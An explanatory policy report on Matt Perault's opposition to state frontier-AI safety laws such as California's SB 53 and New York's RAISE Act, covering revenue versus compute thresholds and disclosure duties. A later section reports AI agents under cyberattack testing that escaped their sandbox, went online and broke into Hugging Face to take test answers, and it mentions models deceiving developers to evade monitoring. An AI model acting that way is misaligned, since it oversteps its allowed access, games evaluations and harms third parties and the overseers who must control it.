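# Matt Perault's opposition to state frontier-AI bills such as SB 53 and RAISE

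## Who Matt Perault is, and what became of SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE

Matt Perault is the head of artificial intelligence policy at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He is a prominent critic of state laws that put safety duties on companies that build AI models. He was head of global policy development at Facebook and later a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, where he directed the Center on Technology Policy. He joined a16z in late 2024, and the firm's biography of him still listed the same role in October 2026.

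Most of the bills at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the law usually defines by the computing power or money spent on training them. The three best-known bills come from California and New York. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on terms that brought it close to SB 53. Perault has also criticised a different kind of statute, Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems.

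Perault thinks states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and leave the national market in AI models to Congress. He set out this position at length with Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). He argues that duties on building models weigh most on "Little Tech", the firm's name for startups and small technology companies, because the largest platforms can absorb the cost. The firm funds such startups, so it has a financial stake in whether these laws pass.

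Perault was already making this case when he was new to the job. In late 2024, he told state officials at a Council of State Governments conference in New Orleans that a heavy burden on model development "has the impact of slowing innovation" and also slows competition, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers are warned that AI regulation could stifle innovation*. He wanted lawmakers to first work out how existing law applies to AI, then fill the gaps, weighing benefits against drawbacks. He pointed them to model legislation from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for states. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in the audience who was preparing her own bill, was not persuaded. She said industry had also asked states to wait for demonstrated harms from social media, and they had waited.

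### SB 1047

Perault had no part in a16z's campaign against SB 1047, since Newsom vetoed the bill before Perault began speaking for the firm. The later bills, SB 53 and RAISE, grew out of SB 1047.

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological or chemical weapon. The state attorney general could have sued over violations.

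Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, made the firm's case against SB 1047 in *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*. Midha said that startups, founders and investors felt "blindsided" and that legislators should have consulted them before drafting the bill. The interview covered an early version, which would have created a new state agency and exposed developers to perjury charges for misstating a model's capabilities to it. Legislators removed both provisions before the final vote, so that part of the firm's critique does not apply to the bill Newsom received.

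Other critics argued that a fixed threshold would become outdated, because it might eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. Carnegie Endowment (2025) records this objection and reports that after the veto, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047, legislators in several states turned from liability towards transparency. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) says Newsom vetoed the bill because it was too broad and did not track risk properly. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies and later urged Newsom to veto SB 53 as well, so its summary is not neutral.

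### SB 53

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, drew on an expert report that Newsom had asked for. Newsom signed the bill, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. His office presented it as "commonsense guardrails" that would leave room for innovation (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

The law mainly requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must cover how the company decides that a model has become dangerously capable, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. The law is concerned with "catastrophic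 risk", which it defines narrowly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk can sue if the company retaliates against them, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. For other breaches, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

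That last figure had been $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the cut among a series of late amendments, nearly all of which helped developers. The amendments removed whistleblower protection for contractors but kept it for employees. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models in internal use, and instead had to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. False statements no longer counted as violations if the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Cities and counties could no longer write their own frontier AI rules. A parallel analysis by the California Legislature adds that legislators made some kinds of incident reportable only if harm had actually occurred.

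Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

### What Perault said about SB 53

Perault has written little that is specific about SB 53, and his detailed published criticism is of other measures. In an essay published on 2 September 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, he and Ramaswamy complained of "proposals in California and New York". But their California example was AB 1018, a bill on discriminatory effects of automated decisions, which they set beside RAISE and Colorado's law.

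The most direct item on record is a podcast episode about SB 53 on which both men appeared before Newsom signed the bill. According to the episode's description on Audible, they argued that attempts to spare Little Tech from AI regulation fail because they rely on the wrong measures, such as the cost of training a model. This is the host's paraphrase of two guests, so it is fair evidence of their position but poor evidence of Perault's exact words. The argument also fits oddly with the final statute, whose heaviest duties depend on a company's revenue, not its training costs.

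A second conversation, a16z's *Who Regulates AI*, sets out the general principle that states risk exceeding their constitutional authority and binding the whole industry when they write rules for how companies build models. The principle is clearly relevant to SB 53, which regulates developers, but readers have to apply it to the bill's clauses themselves.

The firm's reaction to the signing came from Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, rather than from Perault. McCune granted that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for startups but said it "misses an important mark by regulating how the technology is developed", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. McCune also warned that the law could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest companies. The largest developers were calmer. Meta called the law "a positive step"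 and OpenAI was pleased that it opened a path to harmonising with federal rules, though neither had championed the bill. McCune's complaint closely matches Perault's position, and Perault may well agree with all of it.

American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that also speaks in the name of Little Tech, took a softer tone. In *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), the group's executive director, Vanessa Day, said it shared the aim of greater transparency. Day worried that fifty states would each write their own rules for models.

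### RAISE, as passed and as rewritten

Perault and Ramaswamy objected to RAISE's requirements for safety protocols, testing descriptions and safeguards, all of which they expected to pull startups' money and staff away from products. They were writing about the text the legislature passed in June, most of which is no longer the law.

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes early in the next session. Hochul did this with RAISE in December 2025. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill followed in January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It repealed and replaced the entire original article, so summaries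 of RAISE from before that date can mislead.

The two texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the replacement that the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S. 8828. They differ most on these points:

| | As passed, June 2025 | Final text, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such bar |
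| Safeguards | Developer must implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Developer must publish a framework describing its safeguards, and comply with it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
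| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The bar on release did not survive, and the nearest thing to it in the final law is indirect. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks that framework. A company that has promised in its framework not to release a model above some level of danger would therefore break the law by releasing it. But the company sets that level and can change it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days. Under the June text, a court could have judged the risk for itself and the attorney general could have asked for an injunction, whereas the final text's section on violations provides only for civil penalties.

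The 72-hour deadline remains, but far fewer events now trigger it. The June text counted the theft of a model, the critical failure of a safety control or unauthorised use of a model as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. In the final text, theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialised. Only the fourth can cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

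The rewrite is stricter in some respects. The threshold for mass harm dropped from 100 people killed or seriously injured to just over 50. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and publish a transparency report with each new model. They must also file a statement listing their major owners, renew it every two years, and share the cost of the new office that will supervise them. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services and can write further rules, including additional reporting requirements. California's law has no comparable regulator. The requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical in the two states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York did not adopt California's whistleblower protections.

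The final version of RAISE drops one of the three duties that Perault and Ramaswamy singled out for criticism, the free-standing duty to implement safeguards, and instead requires a company to follow its own published framework. Their other complaint, that New York would force a company in Seattle or Austin to publish documents about work done entirely outside the state, applies to the final version at least as strongly, because the rewrite moved the law further towards compelled disclosure.

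### Illinois, and the position in late 2026

Illinois became the third state to adopt this kind of law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and the amended RAISE, while adding stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and barring local governments from regulating AI.

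The Illinois law also revives an idea from SB 1047, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor gets unredacted copies of the company's published documents and any other material the audit reasonably requires, under confidentiality terms the developer may set. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor's report must address whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements. The audit therefore checks whether a company did what it said it would do, but need not determine whether its models are safe. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which run up to $3 million per violation.

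As of December 2026, only California's law is in force among the three. New York's and Illinois's both take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Evidence about how the duties work in practice can therefore come only from California so far, where the law has been in force for less than a year.

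The three state laws share a template, though each new state has added something of its own, so they have not produced the fifty conflicting regimes that opponents of SB 53 warned about. Researchers at the GW Regulatory Studies Center think the three could shape national policy despite federal resistance, because many frontier developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. That would spare companies a patchwork of rules, but Perault also objects to a few large states setting the rules for everyone. The approach has support beyond safety campaigners. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

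California is already considering rules that go beyond transparency. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published in November, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and notes that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November Newsom proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems. He also proposed baseline safety standards for developers, compulsory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, included both outside audits and a means of shutting a model down.

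## Whether safety duties on developers prevent harm

Perault's central objection to SB 53 and RAISE is that they regulate the wrong activity. He wants the law to punish people who use AI to do harm and to leave model development alone, as it mostly does with software development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that no single law dictates how companies build computers or hammers, yet a person who commits a crime with either is liable for it. Lawmakers also imposed no duties on the developers of TCP/IP, a protocol that lets computers exchange data, or of the protocols behind websites and email, but people who broke the law online were still liable.

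The examples are selective. Governments regulate how companies make medicines and aircraft, largely because a defect can kill people before any court can hear a case. The comparison with software is therefore weak evidence until someone shows that a frontier model is more like an email protocol than an aircraft. Perault's argument depends more on his claim that safety duties would achieve very little.

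### Why he doubts that procedures bring safety

In their September 2025 essay, Perault and Ramaswamy say it is unclear whether procedures such as safety protocols and audits correlate with better safety outcomes, which is a weaker claim than saying the procedures fail. They add that a malicious developer could "easily offer technologies that cause harm" as long as it built a compliance operation to carry out the required steps.

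They also expect that a small company required to assess catastrophic risks will have less time for routine safety problems, which may matter to more people. And they worry that developers who must assess risks without a similar assessment of benefits may hold back products that would do far more good than harm. Lost time is less of a concern for the biggest laboratories, which have the heaviest duties under the final laws but can staff both kinds of work. The concern about lost benefits was stronger against RAISE as first passed, because it prohibited some releases. Under the final laws, the company itself decides whether to release a model, and it has strong commercial reasons to consider the benefits.

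By 2026 Perault was calling such measures "paperwork proposals". In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation with Collin McCune, he doubted that an impact assessment would prevent fraud in more than a few cases. He is probably right about fraud, but SB 53 and RAISE are meant to prevent catastrophes.

In the ITIF podcast *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, recorded in June 2025, Perault granted that making development harder could conceivably reduce harm, but said it would also hold back beneficial development. In another interview that year, he accepted that published protocols would probably prevent some incidents, though perhaps very few. He said it would be "a different story" if the burden on developers greatly reduced harm. His disagreement with the bills' supporters is therefore partly about how much harm these duties would prevent,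 which evidence could in principle settle.

### What he would have states do instead

Perault's alternative starts with enforcing existing law. Laws against fraud, unfair business practices and civil-rights violations already apply to people who use AI, and most criminal law is state law. He wants enforcement agencies to have more staff, more money and the technical training to recognise offences involving AI. As a law student, he spent a summer in the Justice Department's civil-rights division, where he saw that lawyers spend most of their time building cases. He expects AI cases to need the same work.

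Where existing law falls short, Perault wants legislators to write rules aimed at "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a statement by the firm and not by Perault alone, proposes that the Justice Department and other agencies map existing law and look for such gaps. It also suggests that a federal office could test models for the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or to evade human control. This goes somewhat beyond punishing harmful use, because the office would measure dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them.

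This programme suits fraud or discrimination, where there is a victim, a culprit and a statute that covers the offence, and it would do more about those harms than SB 53 does. It is harder to apply to rare disasters, because companies hold most of the evidence of marginal risk that Perault wants lawmakers to have before they legislate. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know.

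### Harms that cannot be undone

Nathan Labenz put the opposing case to Perault in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast Labenz hosts. The podcast belonged to a network that a16z had recently bought, though Labenz said the firm had not pressured him.

Labenz compared frontier development to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A virus can accidentally leak from a laboratory, and he thought a sufficiently powerful model might likewise get out of control before any customer had used it. He took no position on where Covid came from, but said that if a laboratory leak had caused more than ten million deaths, fining the laboratory afterwards would hardly be a remedy.

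Labenz also worried about secrecy. AI companies were trying to automate their own research, and he expected the gap between their internal and public models to grow. No rule then required them to disclose what the internal models could do. He conceded that safety plans companies write for themselves are weak protection against disaster. He valued them mainly because they would keep the public from "flying blind".

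Perault replied that the pandemic supported his side. He said society had not created civil or criminal liability for that kind of research even after Covid, presumably because the same work helps scientists fight dangerous viruses. He assumed that releasing such a virus was illegal and thought it should be. He said he did not know how the law treats biological research, and Labenz did not know of any research that had been shut down.

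The United States does regulate gain-of-function research. Under the federal select agent regulations, a laboratory that holds any listed dangerous pathogen or toxin must register, accept inspections and put its staff through security checks. It must also write biosafety and incident-response plans and report any theft, loss or release. Breaking these rules can bring civil or criminal penalties even if nobody falls ill. The government added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS viruses to the list in 2021. On 5 May 2025, shortly before the interview, an executive order directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", the kind Labenz had in mind, until a new policy was ready. The list omits many viruses, and the funding rules do not cover privately funded research. But the comparison still favours Labenz, because for the worst pathogens the law requires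 written safety plans and incident reports from people who have harmed nobody, which is close to what SB 53 requires of AI developers.

Perault gave a better answer to irreversible harm in the conversation with McCune, where he argued that the threat of punishment makes companies take precautions in advance. Deterrence works this way for many risks, but it works less well when a company does not foresee the danger or when the damage would far exceed what the company could pay.

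Perault told Labenz that many disclosure mandates probably violate the First Amendment, and he offered a short list of facts about each model that would help consumers. Facts of that kind, such as the date when a model's training data ends, would help a customer choose a product, but the public would not learn from them what a company's unreleased models can do.

### A defence of RAISE, and a complaint that SB 53 is too weak

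Peter Salib (2025), who is sceptical of most AI regulation, defended RAISE in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. He was answering Kevin Frazier, who had complained in *Lawfare* of vague terms, poorly judged penalties and an overstretched attorney general. He did not discuss Perault. Salib thought Frazier's criticisms were not exactly wrong but tended to become "fully general objections" that would count against any law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. He argued that rejecting RAISE made sense only if critics could describe a better law and had reason to expect Congress to pass one.

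Perault's objection is more specific than Frazier's, because plenty of laws do more than require procedures. But as Salib points out, RAISE as passed was one of them. Besides a published safety protocol, it required appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risks of disaster. The company could choose those safeguards, but a court could find them inadequate. This part of Salib's defence no longer fits the law after Hochul's rewrite.

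Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI regulation, shares some of Perault's doubt. In late 2025 it argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard because nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, and because the law doesn't require those commitments to be any good. ARI reads the law as allowing a large company to announce, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". SB 53 doesn't require even a company that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market to reduce that risk.

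ARI and Perault draw opposite conclusions from this. ARI wants outside verification, minimum standards and emergency powers. Perault wants the law to move away from development altogether, and he told McCune that he would strongly oppose an SB 53-style framework in federal law.

Perault's position is awkward here, because the obvious remedy for empty paperwork is to require results. On the ITIF podcast, the host, Rob Atkinson, said that road-safety regulators do not tell carmakers how to weld, only how strong the joint must be, and Perault agreed. A strength requirement is still a duty on the manufacturer, and it applies before anyone is hurt. Yet when Perault and McCune discussed the AI equivalent, a government test that a model must pass before release, Perault said, "We hear that as licensing." He feared that large companies would come to shape the test in their favour, and would prefer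 a range of affordable tests whose results consumers could compare. His worry about regulatory capture may be sound, but it leads him to oppose a binding standard that would guarantee some results, even though he objects to required procedures because they guarantee none.

### Whether RAISE was only paperwork

Two claims about RAISE in Perault and Ramaswamy's September 2025 essay are also in tension. They write that the bill lacks "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI" and simply requires administrative procedures, but later warn that the "bigger threat" to startups is that it could block a model's release. In their example, a developer in Washington State cannot publish an open-source model because a plaintiff in New York argues that someone else's use of it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

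A power to stop the release of an unreasonably dangerous model is not an administrative procedure. It might still be a bad power, because a court could misjudge the risk and block a harmless model, which would impose a burden with no gain in safety. But the essay does not make that argument. It quotes the duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" and then asserts that the bill contains only procedures. The example of the malicious developer also does not hold under the June text, because good paperwork would not have excused the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

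The warning about a plaintiff was also too broad. Salib notes that the bill forbade suits by private parties, so only the attorney general could have sued.

Hochul's rewrite dropped the ban on release, which Perault and Ramaswamy regarded as the bigger threat, and left mostly the procedures they consider useless. Their complaint about paperwork therefore fits the final law better than the bill they were writing about, although a company can still be fined for breaking its own framework.

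### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and there is little public evidence that it has changed what companies do. The most informative episode came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents, apparently without being told to, exploited an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to take the answers to the test.

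Perault's approach fits this case badly, because there was no criminal user to prosecute and the danger arose inside a laboratory before release, as Labenz had feared. Hugging Face might be able to sue for negligence, but only after the harm was done, and the next victim might suffer worse than a data breach. However, the episode also partly supports Perault, because OpenAI was already subject to SB 53, and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework did not stop the agents.

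SB 53 did not secure a report of the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public. Because the breach injured nobody, only the category for models that deceive their developers could have applied, and that category's conditions are hard to establish before an investigation. Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting duties, and point out that current reports need contain little more than a date and a short summary. The June text of RAISE might well have covered the breach, because it counted some failures of safety controls even when nobody was hurt.

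OpenAI then paused part of its internal work on a later model, Astra, after judging that it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the company is also rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout. A safety framework should produce precautions like these, but nothing shows that SB 53 caused them. The public embarrassment of the breakout explains them at least as well, and AI developers had also made voluntary safety commitments before the law existed.

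Enforcement provides no clearer evidence on whether these duties prevent harm. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53, as published on CounselStack, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from California's public-records law, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the reports have led a company to change course.

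Supporters of regulation responded to the Hugging Face breach by asking for more duties on developers. OpenAI itself said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Scott Wiener, the New York legislator Alex Bores and an Illinois colleague called for an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, 2026, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*). Two weeks later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

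## Which companies should be covered, and what they should disclose

Perault would prefer no duties on model development, but he has proposed two changes to the bills that impose them. He wants legislators to use revenue to decide which companies a bill covers, and to ask developers for a short list of facts instead of risk assessments. The revenue test is a fallback, and when he circulated the idea, the most common response was to ask why anyone would exempt companies from bad policy instead of passing good policy. He called that a fair criticism in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a later a16z conversation with Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm.

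### The case for a revenue threshold

Legislators kept asking the firm how to spare startups from bills aimed at the largest companies. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that the two usual tests fail to spare them. A training-cost threshold covers developers whose models cost more than a set sum to train, and a compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of operations. A small team that wants to compete at the frontier has to spend heavily on training before it has sold anything, so it may exceed either threshold.

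Cost is also hard to assign, because several companies may contribute to one model. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of data, refine it on curated examples, and then improve it further by rewarding good answers. A different company can carry out each stage. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that another spent $40 million to pre-train, the refining developer's training cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, makes cost even harder to assign, because the large model's developer has paid for most of what the small one can do.

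Appenzeller and Perault use the example of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose estimated cost varies by a factor of about a million depending on what the regulator counts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of its own models to generate about a million examples of step-by-step reasoning, then used them to fine-tune Llama, an open model from Meta. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run cost under $1,000. Generating the examples very likely cost millions, and they estimate a total closer to $1 billion if all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research is included.

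A different problem with compute thresholds is that they become outdated. Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb", because chips have become about a thousand times faster in ten years. His example was a threshold of 10^23 operations, but SB 53 and RAISE use 10^26, a thousand times higher. He puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about four quadrillion operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, one chip would need nearly 800 years to reach 10^26, and a chip a thousand times faster would need about ten months. He is probably right that the threshold will look dated within a decade or so, but it won't cover hobbyists soon.

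A revenue threshold avoids most of these problems. Revenue is easy to measure, inflation erodes the threshold slowly, and a company with enough revenue can hire lawyers and auditors. But revenue only indicates whether a company can afford to comply, and a legislator worried about catastrophe also wants to know whether its models are dangerous.

### Whether RAISE would have caught small startups

RAISE had largely dealt with the confusion over cost, which is a real drafting problem. The version the New York legislature passed in June 2025 defined "compute cost" as the cost of computing for the final training run only, at market prices for cloud computing. Failed experiments, data and salaries did not count. A distilled model was covered only if its own final run cost more than $5 million and the model it learned from was a frontier model. At under $1,000, DeepSeek's distilled Llama would have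 been far below that threshold, whatever the research behind it cost.

Perault said on The Cognitive Revolution that he saw nothing to stop RAISE's $100 million threshold from being cumulative, so a startup that built enough $25 million models would eventually become a "large developer". He was right that the total was cumulative and had no time limit. But it included only spending on frontier models, and an ordinary frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million by itself. A startup's $25 million models would therefore not have counted toward the total, however many it trained from scratch.

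The exception is distillation, because a $25 million model distilled from a frontier model, with similar capabilities, would also have counted as a frontier model. A fifth such model would have taken a company's total past $100 million and made it a large developer. Perault's claim that "every startup would eventually become a large developer" therefore holds only for startups that repeatedly run very expensive distillations.

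An earlier draft may have contributed to the misreading. As introduced, the New York State Senate bill counted a company as a large developer only if it had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million. Perault still described a $5 million test for each model in his later conversation with Appenzeller, although the passed text applied that figure only to distilled models.

If only the final run counts toward cost, a company can avoid coverage by moving expensive work into earlier stages or having someone else do it. Appenzeller expects large companies to exploit this, for example by paying a foreign firm to train an open model and then building on it. This narrow definition could therefore miss capable models, but a broad one could cover startups that did little of the training. Compute thresholds can also miss capable systems made by combining models. Fenwick's *Technological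 Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes researchers who combined six openly available models and outperformed GPT-4o, then a leading model, on one benchmark, although each of the six had used less than 10^26 operations.

### How high the line should be

In their essay, Appenzeller and Perault offered $550 billion and $100 billion as possible models and rejected $5 million as too low, but they did not commit to a figure.

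The $550 billion comes from the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill in Congress about dominant online platforms. They present it as a revenue threshold, but it is also a market value threshold. Under the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2023), a platform's owner could meet the size test with $550 billion in annual US sales, an average market value of $550 billion, or a very large number of users. The market value test is much easier to meet than the sales test, since investors value many technology companies at several times their yearly sales. A newer version, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, uses $175 billion in average annual gross revenue instead.

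The $100 billion figure comes from the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 668*, a disclosure bill for companies that use AI to serve people in Texas. The bill would also have covered any company more than 25 percent owned by one that large. The $5 million figure comes from a 2025 proposal to amend Colorado's AI law, and the exemption was even narrower than Appenzeller and Perault suggested. According to the Colorado General Assembly, to qualify, a developer also had to have raised less than $10 million from outside investors and been in business for under five years, so many venture-backed startups would have lost the exemption before they sold anything.

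SB 53 sets its size threshold at $500 million in annual gross revenue, counting affiliates, and the final version of RAISE adopts the same figure. The table applies the main size tests to three developers, with approximate revenue for 2025. It leaves out each bill's other conditions.

| Size test | Alphabet, Google's parent (about $400 billion) | OpenAI (about $13 billion) | Safe Superintelligence (none) |
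|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million spent training frontier models (RAISE as passed) | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Over $500 million in revenue (SB 53 and final RAISE) | Covered | Covered | Too small |
| At least $100 billion in revenue (Texas) | Covered | Too small, unless a company above the line owns over 25 percent | Too small, with the same exception |
| Over $550 billion in US sales (2023 Senate bill) | Too small | Too small | Too small |

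A $100 billion threshold would protect startups, but it would also exempt OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face. That would make it a poor choice for a law about catastrophic risk.

A revenue test can also be too narrow. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded, was thought to be doing large training runs without any revenue. RAISE as passed would have covered such a company, but a revenue test exempts it from the heaviest duties until its sales are large, even if its models become dangerous first. This is a serious gap if the danger can arise inside a laboratory.

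Perault and Appenzeller have since criticized the $500 million threshold too. They cite a company with only tens of employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after selling a product for about 15 months. Perault complained that SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google, though he accepted that a legislator might reasonably tell such a company to hire a general counsel. But revenue alone does not bring a company under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that under the New York version, companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. Appenzeller did not say whether the company had trained its own frontier model.

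### Market concentration and the case for counting compute

Sponsors often defend these bills by saying they would affect only a handful of companies. Perault told Nathan Labenz that this was "the thing we fear most". He thinks lawmakers who design a law for five or ten companies are accepting a concentrated market and helping to create one, because each new duty makes it harder for a small team to join those companies. He expects the result to resemble the old telephone industry, with a few closely supervised firms that have little reason to innovate. He acknowledged that it would also leave a16z with fewer startups to invest in at the frontier.

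Labenz replied that the industry is already concentrated. When he asks people to name the top AI companies, they list three to ten, which he attributes to the enormous cost of the computing that frontier models need. Perault accepted that such barriers exist but asked why legislators would add another.

The answer depends on how large the added barrier is, and neither Perault nor Appenzeller has put a figure on it. Perault said a technical colleague had told him that every model costs $100 million to build. If that is true of frontier models, the cost of training excludes far more startups than the cost of writing a safety framework. Appenzeller's argument about time is better. He describes companies of seven people, mostly with doctorates in computer science, who have raised enough to buy a lot of computing power but have nobody who knows how to write an impact report. Some of the firm's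 startups spent $100 million on training in their first year. A legal duty might cost them little money but still take weeks of attention from people who are racing a competitor.

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly agree that compute is a crude measure, but defend it as a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, GovAI researchers argue that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. Developers can also measure it early, whereas any revenue comes only after release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, adds that because frontier training is expensive, regulators can use compute to target potentially dangerous systems "without burdening small companies". It concedes that better algorithms could let developers build an advanced model with much less compute, and treats crossing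 the threshold as a reason for closer scrutiny.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended pairing compute thresholds with exemptions and tiered requirements. They wanted definitions that track risk, resist evasion and can change. Appenzeller disputes the link between size and risk, because a small model trained narrowly on rockets might know more about them than a large general one. He also said that current models could handle only very simple tasks by themselves, for minutes or hours, but that claim has been hard to maintain since the Hugging Face breach. His point about specialised models still holds, and no threshold based on size would catch them.

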